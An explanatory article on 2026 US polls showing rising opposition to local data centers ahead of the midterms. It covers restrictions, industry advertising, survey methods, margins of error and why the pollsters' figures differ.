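# Polling on US opposition to data centers in the 2026 midterm campaigns

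## Data centers, the 2026 midterms and how opinion polls work

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026 Americans began to fight over data centers at town meetings and in statehouses, and by late summer candidates for Congress and governor were arguing about them too. Several national surveys in the weeks before the November 3 midterm elections found that most Americans did not want a data center near them. The AI industry and its political groups ran advertisements in response.

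### What developers are building, and where

The United States has had data centers for decades, but Hatfield (2026) attributes the rapid recent growth in their number to AI in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*. Companies train and run AI models on many thousands of specialized chips working at once. The chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, which operators often remove with water. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, an article for the rural news site The Daily Yonder, Tilton (2026) writes that the new AI campuses need much more land, electricity and water than the centers of the 2000s and 2010s.

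A hyperscale data center is a very large one, often using as much electricity as a city. There is no agreed threshold for "very large". New York's rules start at 50 megawatts, roughly the average draw of 40,000 American homes, and the law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026) estimates that a center of that size typically covers at least 150,000 square feet. Montgomery County, Maryland, set its threshold at 25 megawatts, S&P Global reported. Some projects are much larger. In spring 2026, the county commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted to advance a 40,000-acre campus, more than twice the size of Manhattan, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

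The best public count comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research organization. Using an industry database, Seets and Radde (2026) found in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* that more than 3,000 data centers were operating in February 2026 and more than 1,500 were in development. About 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Of the planned data centers, 39% would go into counties that have none, and nearly half would be in the South. Virginia has the most planned, with 287, followed by Texas with 170 and Georgia with 141. The planned total is only a rough guide to future construction because it includes "land banked" sites as well as those where work has begun.

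Developers are moving to rural areas because land in the older markets is scarce, permits take longer and residents are less patient, according to *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier. Even so, Seets and Radde calculated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center, and another 4% live that close only to a planned one. The remaining 58% have neither within five miles, as far as the database shows, so a pollster's question about a data center nearby is hypothetical for them.

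### Who decides whether one goes up

Counties and towns usually decide first whether a data center can be built, through zoning rules that govern what owners may do with their land. Where an ordinance makes data centers a "by-right" use, a developer who meets the general standards can build without a special vote. Tech Policy Press reported that many counties, including Loudoun County in Virginia, have switched to special permits that require site assessments, noise studies and public hearings. A few towns have removed data centers from their lists of permitted uses.

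State agencies issue environmental permits, and in some states an energy commission decides where a large user may connect to the power grid. State utility regulators also approve electricity rates, which determine how much of the cost of new power lines and plants is passed on to ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay electricity bills.

States can also overrule local governments. According to The Regulatory Review, West Virginia forbids counties and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way," and 38 states offer the industry tax incentives. In Texas, Hood County commissioners twice rejected a moratorium (a temporary halt on permits or construction) after a state senator warned that they had no legal power to impose one. Hill County imposed one in May 2026 but rescinded it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

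The federal government has less direct control over where data centers are built. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws, though a December 2025 executive order exempts data center laws from that plan. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that the same order directs agencies to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws," and that this part has no exemption for data centers.

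### Restrictions in force by September 2026

New York was the first state to pause permits for large data centers. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, which applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more. For up to a year, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation will issue no new discretionary permits for them while another agency studies their effects. The pause covers pending applications unless the department has already deemed them complete. An Associated Press story in Newsday reported that nobody could build a large data center in the state during that time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the order more narrowly in *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026), noting that it pauses permits and does not prohibit data centers. New York's legislature had passed a more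 extensive moratorium in June, which Hochul had not signed by late August. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on April 24, saying she would have signed it with an exemption for one project already under way, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026).

Texas followed on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted approvals for data centers seeking to join the state's main grid until regulators could audit them. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, with a combined demand of over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest load the grid has ever carried. Abbott said data centers made up about 90% of the new requests. State officials knew little about them. Regulators had asked 377 companies about their water and power use, and 28 replied.

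The Texas pause does not apply to data centers that generate their own power on site, or to places such as El Paso that lie outside the main grid. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that Abbott set no date for finishing the audit. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle."

How many local governments had limits by then depends on what one counts:

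- Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news site Heatmap, found more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned construction, a figure that appears in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*.
- Tilton, using records from the nonprofit FracTracker Alliance, looked at nearly 700 local measures as of August, 84% of them enacted. Her total includes zoning updates and proposals, and one place can have several.
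- GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks local government meetings, counted only moratoriums, and found that 270 jurisdictions had adopted one by early September.

Any of the three supports the statement "hundreds of places have restricted data centers," but none measures how much construction has stopped. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that when there were a little over 300 local bans, they had delayed three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. This may be partly because only a quarter of the measures Tilton examined were in rural areas, where most of the new building is due to happen, though she defines rural by county and Pew does not. Local opposition can also stop projects in other ways, such as lawsuits and refused permits, and The Regulatory Review cites an estimate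 that it blocked or delayed $156 billion of development in 2025.

### What was at stake on November 3

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters were choosing the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and 36 governors. Republicans were defending narrow majorities in both chambers. Several cities and counties also put data center restrictions on the ballot.

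Texas shows why politicians were nervous. The state has not elected a Democratic governor in more than 35 years, yet a summer Fox News poll had Abbott only one point ahead of Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative who dismissed his pause as too weak. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* links some of Abbott's lost support to data centers and new transmission lines in rural areas. However, a single poll of a governor's race cannot isolate their effect from that of other issues. In Ohio, Republicans feared the issue could cost them a Senate seat, according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

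President Donald Trump had earlier tried to address complaints about electricity bills by writing that technology companies must "pay their own way," the Daily Herald reported. In August 2026 he defended data centers outright, arguing that Texas would be making a mistake if it refused them because the industry "could be bigger than oil," Goldenstein (2026) reported in The Texas Tribune. In an interview that aired in full on August 23, he said data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants," according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). Some are doing so, but the queue in Texas consists of projects that want a grid connection, so the claim does not hold for the industry as a whole.

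On August 31 Trump went further, writing that communities should turn data centers away only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor." Some of his supporters reacted badly to the post. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) describes Republicans in battleground states who had already spent weeks gradually distancing themselves from his position.

### Super PACs and issue advertising

US rules on funding political advertising depend on who spends the money and on the advertisement's message. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its spending to the Federal Election Commission and name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. A donor can still avoid being named by giving to a nonprofit that gives to the super PAC, because the report then lists the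 nonprofit instead.

Issue advertising promotes a view on a policy without asking people to vote for or against a candidate. A nonprofit that pays for it generally does not have to tell the Federal Election Commission who its donors are. One exception covers television and radio advertisements that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 60 days of a general election, a window that opened on September 4 in 2026. A sponsor that spends more than $10,000 on these advertisements in a year must report them. The rule does not cover an advertisement that praises data centers without mentioning a candidate. Broadcasters must keep public records of who bought airtime on national political issues, so outsiders can trace some of the spending, though not the people who funded it. The industry used both issue advertising and election spending. Build American AI, an advocacy group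 that had $50 million to spend on defending data centers, has ties to a super PAC, Leading the Future.

### How a poll works

A national poll uses the answers of one or two thousand people, sometimes more, to estimate what over 260 million adults think. Its quality depends first on how those people were recruited. For a probability sample, the pollster chooses respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago that polls jointly with the Associated Press, builds its panel by drawing households at random from a list that covers about 97% of US households, then contacting them by mail, email and telephone and at the door. Most households never take part. For one poll in late July, AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) gives a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7% among panel members, which multiply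 to an overall response rate of 7.4%.

An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, often for small rewards. The July Harvard Harris Poll (2026) of 1,776 registered voters is an example. Such polls are fast and cheap, but nobody can calculate the chance that any given American would be included. They also attract bogus respondents who click through for the money, and Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes bad actors who use AI to fake responses at scale. In August, the Pew Research Center (2026) published a study of three defenses: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and a check of each respondent against a national voter file.

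Pollsters of both kinds then weight the answers. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, the pollster counts each of them as two people and everyone else as 0.89 of a person, which restores the right proportions. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that is missing from the list. If people who are angry about a data center are also more willing to answer questions about it, adjusting for age and education will not remove all of the resulting bias.

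Even a perfectly random sample will miss the true figure a little, by chance. The margin of error is the range within which that chance would usually move a result. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence at 95%. Macmillan's *Margin of error and all that*, a textbook chapter, spells out what that means: if a pollster drew many samples by the same method, 95% of them would give a result within the margin of the truth. The other 5% would miss by more, and nobody can tell from a single poll which sort it is.

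The AP-NORC poll of July 7–24, which found growing concern about AI's effect on the environment, had 3,424 respondents. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin, so p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/3,424, or 0.000073. The square root is 0.00854, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0167, or about 1.7 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports a margin of 2.2 points. The reported margin is larger because of weighting. When some answers count double and others count for less than one, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, which increases random error. The 3,424 interviews were worth about as much as 2,000 from a simple random sample.

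Langer Research Associates, a polling firm, warns that many published polls leave out this adjustment for weighting and so understate their margins of error. Readers can check by running the formula themselves. Heatmap (2026) reported a margin of 1.6 points for its May poll of 4,118 registered voters. The formula without the adjustment gives 1.5, so the reported margin includes almost no allowance for weighting. Opt-in samples have a more basic problem, because the formula assumes random selection. The July AP-NORC poll combined NORC's random panel with a panel that is not a probability sample, so its 2.2-point margin depends partly on the assumption that weighting made the second group resemble the first.

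Margins of error are larger for subgroups and for differences between figures. The late-July AP-NORC poll had a margin of 3.7 points overall, but 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. Net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, can have a margin nearly twice that of either figure, because a person who changes sides lowers one and raises the other. The same applies to a candidate's lead, so Abbott's one-point lead was in effect a tie. The margin for a change between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If each poll has a margin of 2.2 points, a change has to exceed about 3.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

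A poll's margin of error does not account for the wording of its questions. One respondent may take "your area" to mean the whole county and another the next street, and interviewing more people does not resolve that ambiguity.

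## National polls on a data center near home

In four national surveys in the news in September 2026, the share of people who said they opposed a new data center in their own area ranged from 46% to 75%. The lowest and highest figures came from interviews in the same week of August. Opponents clearly outnumbered supporters in all four surveys, but the size of the opposition matters to a candidate deciding whether to defend a local project.

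### The four surveys

NBC News's Decision Desk poll had the largest sample, with more than 7,000 adults. The online survey company SurveyMonkey conducted it, and NBC released it on Sunday, September 6. Steve Kornacki, who presents NBC's polling, read the question on air as "Would you support or oppose the construction of a data center in your area?", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Steve Kornacki*. The poll found 69% opposed and 31% in support. KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) adds that 45% were strongly opposed and 9% strongly in support, so about two-thirds of the opponents felt strongly but fewer than a third of the supporters did. Because the two totals add up to 100%, NBC must either have given people no way to say they were unsure or have left out those who did.

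YouGov interviewed 1,592 adult citizens on August 28–31 in its regular polling for The Economist (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). It chose them from its opt-in panel to resemble the citizen population (YouGov, *Trump's job approval, immigration and assimilation, vaccines, and more*, 2026). Nearly two-thirds opposed a data center in their community. Asked about the country as a whole, 51% called building new data centers a bad thing and 20% called it a good thing (YouGov, *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026).

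YouGov had asked about both subjects three months earlier, in the May 29–June 1 poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026). When asked "Would you support or oppose a new data center being built in your community?", 60% were opposed, 24% were in support and 16% were not sure. In both polls, more people opposed a local data center than thought new ones were bad for the country, which suggests that some would accept them elsewhere. But the answer choices may have created part of that gap. In the earlier poll, 17% said data centers were "neither good nor bad" for the country, and the local question had no such middle answer.

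The highest opposition figure came from Heatmap Pro. Its pollster, Embold Research, surveyed 2,045 registered voters on August 8–13 by texting them a link to an online questionnaire. Three-quarters would oppose a new data center near where they live, and more than six in ten would strongly oppose it, NationofChange reported. Only 4% would strongly support one. Net support was −43 points among Republicans, −65 among independents and −75 among Democrats. The poll covered only registered voters, though headlines about it tended to refer to "Americans."

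Heatmap had asked the question in the same words three times before. In August 2025 the public was evenly divided, with 43% in support and 42% opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August, with more than half of the increase coming between February and May. The rise from 70% to 75% is larger than chance would usually produce, since the two polls' reported margins of error imply a margin of about 2.8 points for the change. Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, described the year's movement as 33 points, which is the increase in the opposed share alone. Net support must have fallen by more than 40 points, because it began at +1 and was −43 or lower in every party group by August 2026.

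The lowest figure came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to build more data centers. The consulting firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online for ITIF on August 8–12. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46% opposed new data centers in their communities and 26% supported them. ITIF published the results on August 26, and articles such as Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* were still circulating them in September.

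| Sponsor and pollster | Interviews | Sample | Location asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, SurveyMonkey | Released September 6 | More than 7,000 adults | "In your area" | 69% opposed (45% strongly), 31% in support |
| The Economist/YouGov | August 28–31 | 1,592 adult citizens, opt-in | Respondent's community | Nearly two-thirds opposed |
| Heatmap Pro, Embold Research | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters, text-to-web | Near where respondents live | 75% opposed (more than 60% strongly) |
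| ITIF, Public First | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults, online | Respondent's community | 46% opposed, 26% in support |

On September 22, the Pew Research Center also published survey findings in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), but Pew asked how comfortable people would be with a data center nearby. Someone can be uncomfortable with a project without opposing it, so the Pew result does not belong in the same table.

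### How data centers compare with other projects

Public First asked about ten kinds of local development, and data centers came last. New housing was the most popular, with 58% in support and 15% opposed. People favored a warehouse, also a large, plain building, by 44% to 23%. They were almost evenly divided over a power plant or other electric infrastructure, at 35% to 33%. Net support for a data center was −20 points, 22 points lower than for a power plant.

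The comparison is useful because some people object to any construction near them and some tend to answer survey questions negatively, which would lower the scores of all ten projects. But the data center was the only one with more opponents than supporters. Only 28% took neither side on it, about the same as for housing (27%) and less than for any of the other eight.

Public First also asked what should happen to nearby land that had no viable use other than a data center. Forty-nine percent would leave it undeveloped and 33% would build the data center. Fifty-six percent of people planning to vote Democratic in the midterms preferred to leave the land undeveloped, as did 44% of those planning to vote Republican.

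Another set of questions concerned construction in America generally, and varied what the building was for:

- Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage had 42% in support and 24% opposed.
- Data centers for government data had 37% in support and 26% opposed.
- Office space for a new AI laboratory had 34% in support and 29% opposed.
- Data centers for training AI models had 31% in support and 33% opposed.

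ITIF describes the support for banking and streaming centers as a majority, though 42% is only a plurality. Net support was still 20 points lower for the AI version, which might be much the same building. Democratic voters supported the banking version by 41% to 27% but opposed the AI version by 41% to 29%. Republican voters favored both, the banking version by 54% to 19% and the AI version by 46% to 24%.

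Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, takes this as evidence that opponents object partly to AI itself, and that developers face more than the usual resistance to a big building. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) adds that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers than others. Cause and effect could run either way, since someone angry about a data center down the road may come to think worse of AI. The purpose questions are better evidence for Wride's view, because the same people judged both kinds of data center. However, they saw the purposes as a set, which may have encouraged them to draw distinctions they would not have made unprompted.

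In the same survey, a permanent statewide ban had net approval of +20 points, according to Route Fifty. Some milder state measures had higher net approval, including one that would give residents a binding vote on local projects.

### Why the figures run from 46% to 75%

The ITIF and Heatmap polls are the hardest to reconcile. Public First and Embold Research started interviewing on the same day and finished a day apart, so no news event can explain the 29-point difference between the polls. Chance can't explain it either, because the standard formula gives each poll a margin of error of about 2.2 points and the difference between them a margin of about 3.1. Weighting would increase those margins, but not nearly enough to account for the difference.

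Heatmap polled only registered voters, but that cannot explain the whole gap either. At least two-thirds of American adults are registered. If 75% of registered adults opposed a nearby data center and no unregistered adults did, opposition among all adults would still be at least 50%, higher than Public First found. At least some of the difference must come from how the two firms recruited people and what they asked.

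#### Whether people can avoid taking a side

Pollsters differ in how easy they make it to avoid taking a side. A neutral or "not sure" option lowers both opposition and support. One way to adjust for this is to calculate opposition only among people who took a side. In the ITIF survey, 46% were opposed and 26% were in support, so 64% of those who took a side were opposed.

The table applies the same calculation to four other polls. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports one of them, a March poll in which 71% were opposed and 27% in favor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports another, a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, in which 61% were opposed.

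| Survey | Opposed | In support | Took no side | Opposed among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |
| NBC News, released September 6 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 60% | 24% | 16% | 71% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |

The adjustment reduces the range from 25 points to 17, so the neutral option explains only part of the spread. It also changes the order of the polls, moving opposition in Annenberg's poll from 10 points below Gallup's to 9 points above.

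The calculation assumes that people who took no side would divide like everyone else if they had to choose, and they might not. The ITIF result would match NBC's 69% to 31% only if the 28% who took no side split 23 to 5 against data centers. Annenberg's result would match NBC's only if the 25% in the middle split 17 to 8 in favor, so no single split of undecided people would make all three polls agree.

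Responses to ITIF's question about unused land suggest that some of the undecided may be open to a data center. When the choice was between a data center and empty land, support for the data center was 7 points higher than on the ordinary local question, while opposition was only 3 points higher. But the question described land that was good for nothing else, which is an especially favorable case for a data center.

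In February, 51% of Heatmap's respondents opposed a data center near home. In March, Gallup's figure was 71%. Opinion was moving quickly that spring, but probably not by 20 points in a few weeks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Gallup had interviewed a random national sample of 1,000 adults by telephone. Telephone interviewers often do not read out "no opinion" as a choice, and only 2% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. The 48% of Heatmap's respondents who were not opposed included people who were unsure, some of whom might well have told a Gallup interviewer that they were opposed.

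#### How near is "near"

Most of these polls did not define "your area" or "your community," but two October polls named a distance. Half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In CNBC's poll, 63% opposed one within ten miles and 13% supported it, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

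The three-mile question produced less opposition than the ten-mile one, so other differences between the two polls evidently outweighed any effect of distance. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask randomly chosen halves of one sample about different distances.

Few opponents of data centers seem to have a particular one in mind. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI labs, found in June that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Since 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center, many opponents probably live near one without knowing it.

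#### Whether the question mentions AI

Polls that mentioned AI in their questions got much the same results as those that did not. Gallup mentioned it, as did the University of Virginia. The university's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults about a data center "in your local area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology." It let people answer "No opinion," and 65% were opposed. NBC's question, as Kornacki read it, did not mention AI, and neither did YouGov's local question in the spring.

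In a direct test, mentioning AI had a small effect on opposition to data centers. In April the polling firm Change Research gave 2,702 registered voters one of two descriptions of data centers before asking about building them nationally. The firm's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports 55% opposed when the description mentioned AI and 51% when it mentioned only storing and processing data. If each version went to half the sample, the margin of error for that difference is about 3.8 points even before weighting, so the 4-point effect may be little more than chance.

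This seems to conflict with the 20-point difference Public First found between banking and AI training. Probably most people already associated data centers with AI by 2026, so mentioning AI told them nothing new, while specifying online banking removed the association. YouGov's respondents may also have had AI in mind because seven numbered questions about it came immediately before the two on data centers in the May 29–June 1 poll. In one of the seven, people responded to a statement that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth.

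An introduction can also favor one side. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that before asking about a local project in June, the pollster told 1,129 likely voters that the industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems." Rasley's *Data Centers* reports that 52% were opposed, including 35% strongly. That was 8 points lower than YouGov had found three weeks earlier with no such introduction. Telling people the data centers were needed may have reduced opposition, but Rasmussen also polled a different population, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect.

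News reports sometimes reworded the questions again. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes NBC's respondents as opposing AI data centers "near their homes," though the question Kornacki read out mentioned neither AI nor homes.

#### Who recruited the sample and who paid

NBC's sample was more than three times the size of Heatmap's. With 7,000 respondents, the margin-of-error formula gives about 1.2 points, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between people who answer online surveys and people who don't. Heatmap's reported margin of 2.3 points, like the one for its May poll, includes almost no allowance for weighting. The Economist/YouGov poll did allow for weighting and reported a margin of 3.5 points for 1,604 people, so Heatmap's poll looks more precise by comparison than it is.

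People with strong opinions may be more likely to answer text-to-web polls, since most people ignore unexpected political texts. That might help explain why more than 60% of Heatmap's respondents were strongly opposed, compared with between 43% and 48% in the NBC, Gallup and spring YouGov polls. Those three polls recruited people in different ways, and one used quite different answer options from the other two. Their similar results make strong opposition a steadier measure than total opposition, probably because people with firm views give the same answer whatever the alternatives. A fair estimate is that somewhat under half of adults were strongly opposed in the spring and summer.

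The two polls that found the least opposition over the summer had sponsors friendly to the industry. In June, Milltown Partners found that 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed one, Axios reported. Few 2026 polls have found more supporters than opponents. But the same respondents favored a moratorium on new construction by 49% to 16%, so few of them can have been very enthusiastic about data centers.

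ITIF's low figure probably has more to do with its pollster, Public First, than with its politics. The think tank's own headline called data centers the least favored form of development, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide opposition. Public First also ran Politico's monthly poll from January to July. Politico, a news organization with no obvious reason to want a low number, reported only 28% opposition in January, a month before Heatmap found 51%. Public First's samples or answer options seem to produce lower opposition figures regardless of the client.

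Heatmap Pro has its own business interest, because it sells data on local resistance to data centers. That might be a reason to doubt the level of opposition it found, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the trend, since Heatmap used the same wording when the public was evenly divided.

### When the interviews took place

Hardly any respondents in these surveys could have seen the industry's September advertisements, so the results can't show that the advertisements failed. The Annenberg survey ended in mid-July, Public First and Embold Research had finished by August 13, and YouGov had finished by August 31. NBC released its poll on September 6, so it could have included a few days of September at most.

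By then, however, people had heard a lot about data centers. The New York and Texas pauses both came before the ITIF and Heatmap interviews began, the Texas one by only five days. Trump's "backwards and poor" post appeared on YouGov's last day of interviewing, so it could have influenced only answers given that day. Route Fifty noted that candidates for governor in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania had released television ads before September that attacked opponents as too supportive of data centers.

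The same delay probably affected *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026), which reported on October 5 that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed new facilities. The most likely source is the Economist/YouGov poll of August 28–31, which YouGov had published under a headline that also said "nearly two-thirds," though the University of Virginia's 65% would fit the phrase as well. If the source was the YouGov poll, the answers were five weeks old and predated most of the fall campaign.

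## How opposition grew, who shares it and how much people know

In Heatmap Pro's four polls, opposition to a nearby data center rose by 33 points in a year. Four other organizations also repeated a question about local data centers in 2025 and 2026, and a newspaper and a university did so in Virginia. These five series all moved in the same direction as Heatmap Pro's, which makes it less likely that the rise reflects something peculiar to its samples.

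### The Annenberg surveys

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether people would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area," and let them answer "neither." Its first survey, of 1,330 adult citizens, ran from February 17 to March 20, 2026. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 49% opposed construction, 21% supported it and 30% were neutral. In the second survey, of 1,320 people in June and July, 61% opposed it and 14% supported it. Each survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

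Combining those margins by the usual formula gives the margin for a change between the two surveys:

√(3.5² + 3.5²) = √24.5 ≈ 4.9

The 12-point rise was more than twice its 4.9-point margin of error. That margin is smaller than the two surveys' margins added together because their errors will sometimes cancel out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains the full results, puts the rise at 11.8 points before rounding, with a 95% range of 6.9 to 16.6.

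The formula is meant for two separate samples, but 1,241 of Annenberg's respondents took part in both surveys. Comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 12.5 points, with a narrower range of 9.0 to 16.1. This is the best evidence of change in any of the series, because the rise can't be the result of more opponents being recruited for the summer survey. But being asked about AI in the spring may have made some people pay more attention to data centers afterwards.

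All of the net growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%. The share somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%.

People did not turn against AI itself over the same months. The share expecting it to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the 4.9 points that chance could account for. Miquel Vila, an analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Fortune that some people now oppose data centers because they see them as "the embodiment of AI" (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). Dislike of AI may well explain part of the opposition, but it can explain the rise between March and July only if people who already disliked AI began connecting it with data centers during those months.

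### Four more series

Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a larger increase over a longer period. In December 2025, 42% of voters opposed data centers in or near their community. By July 19–20, 2026, 63% of 1,100 likely voters did. Support fell from 33% to 27%, while the share taking neither side dropped from 25% to 10%. On balance, most of the new opponents had previously taken neither side.

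Change Research has the longest of these national series, and it asked about three locations. In March 2025, 51% of registered voters supported data centers in their local area and 26% were opposed. Opposition reached 52% in December and 65% in April 2026. The 13-point rise between the last two polls exceeds the 3.4-point margin of error for the change, which comes from the polls' own margins of 2.7 and 2.0 points. Like Emerson's, these samples were not purely random, so this test is only a rough guide.

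Change Research found that opposition to building data centers anywhere in the United States rose from 14% to about 53% in 13 months, the same 39-point increase as for local opposition. If people had objected only to construction near their own homes, local opposition should have risen faster.

In polls for Politico, Public First asked people about a data center within three miles of their home. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes the January poll of 2,093 adults, in which 37% supported one and 28% opposed it. By July, 24% were in support and 41% were opposed. "It's rare to see political attitudes change this fast," Seb Wride of Public First told Politico.

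| Series | Location asked about | First poll | Latest poll | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Respondent's area | February–March 2026: 49% opposed, 21% in support | June–July 2026: 61% opposed, 14% in support | −28 to −46 |
| Emerson College Polling | In or near respondent's community | December 2025: 42% opposed, 33% in support | July 2026: 63% opposed, 27% in support | −9 to −36 |
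| Change Research | Respondent's local area | March 2025: 26% opposed, 51% in support | April 2026: 65% opposed, 25–26% in support | +25 to about −40 |
| Politico/Public First | Within three miles of home | January 2026: 28% opposed, 37% in support | July 2026: 41% opposed, 24% in support | +9 to −17 |

Net support for data centers fell by almost the same amount in Politico's and Emerson's polls, 26 points in one series and 27 in the other, although opposition rose 13 points in Politico's and 21 in Emerson's. The share of respondents who took neither side hardly changed in Politico's polls, from 36% in January to 35% in July, but it shrank in Emerson's.

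Only 35% of Virginia's registered voters said in March 2026 that they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% in 2023 (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*). The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School polled 1,101 voters drawn at random from a voter database. The 2026 poll's margin of error was 3.4 points, so the 34-point fall is far larger than chance would produce. With only two polls, nobody can tell when between them opinion changed. Support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs also fell, from 61% to 37%.

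### Did Democrats drive the rise?

Long and Blaeser (2026) wrote in Politico's *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that attitudes toward data centers had become more polarized as well as more negative. Between January and July, opposition rose from 33% to 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and from 26% to 33% among those who voted for Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026).

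Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed data centers in the summer. Since the spring, opposition had risen by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Much of this disagreement is about the overall level of opposition, and the pollsters broadly agree on the gap between the parties. Democrats were 20 points more opposed than Republicans in Politico's July poll and 15 points in Annenberg's. In Change Research's April poll, 73–76% of Democrats and 53–55% of Republicans opposed local construction, a gap of about 20 points. Whether Republican opposition is above or below 50% depends on how much opposition a poll finds overall, and Public First's polls consistently find less than others.

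The neutral option explains some of that. A third of Trump voters in Politico's July poll took neither side, and 49% of the rest were opposed, which left opposition far short of a majority. Among Annenberg's Republicans, 27% took no side, and 74% of the rest were opposed. The two polls therefore still differ widely when neutral respondents are excluded.

Politico's three-mile limit also doesn't explain its lower figures. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares questions from three pollsters and finds that support falls as the data center gets closer. In Change Research's April poll, the same respondents were 8 or 9 points more opposed to a data center near their own home than to one in their local area. Naming a short distance should therefore have raised Politico's opposition figures. Politico and Annenberg also group people differently. Politico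 sorted respondents by their 2024 vote, which leaves out nonvoters, while Annenberg sorted them by party and counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

The polls disagree on whether the parties moved apart. The gap in opposition between Democrats and Republicans grew from 7 points to 20 in Politico's polling but fell from 18 to 15 in Annenberg's. Annenberg interviewed only 515 Republicans and 643 Democrats in the summer, so after allowing for weighting, the margin of error for the change in opposition is about 8 points among Republicans and 7 among Democrats. Opposition clearly grew in both parties, but Annenberg's survey is too small to show where it grew faster. The 13-point increase in Politico's gap is probably too large to be chance.

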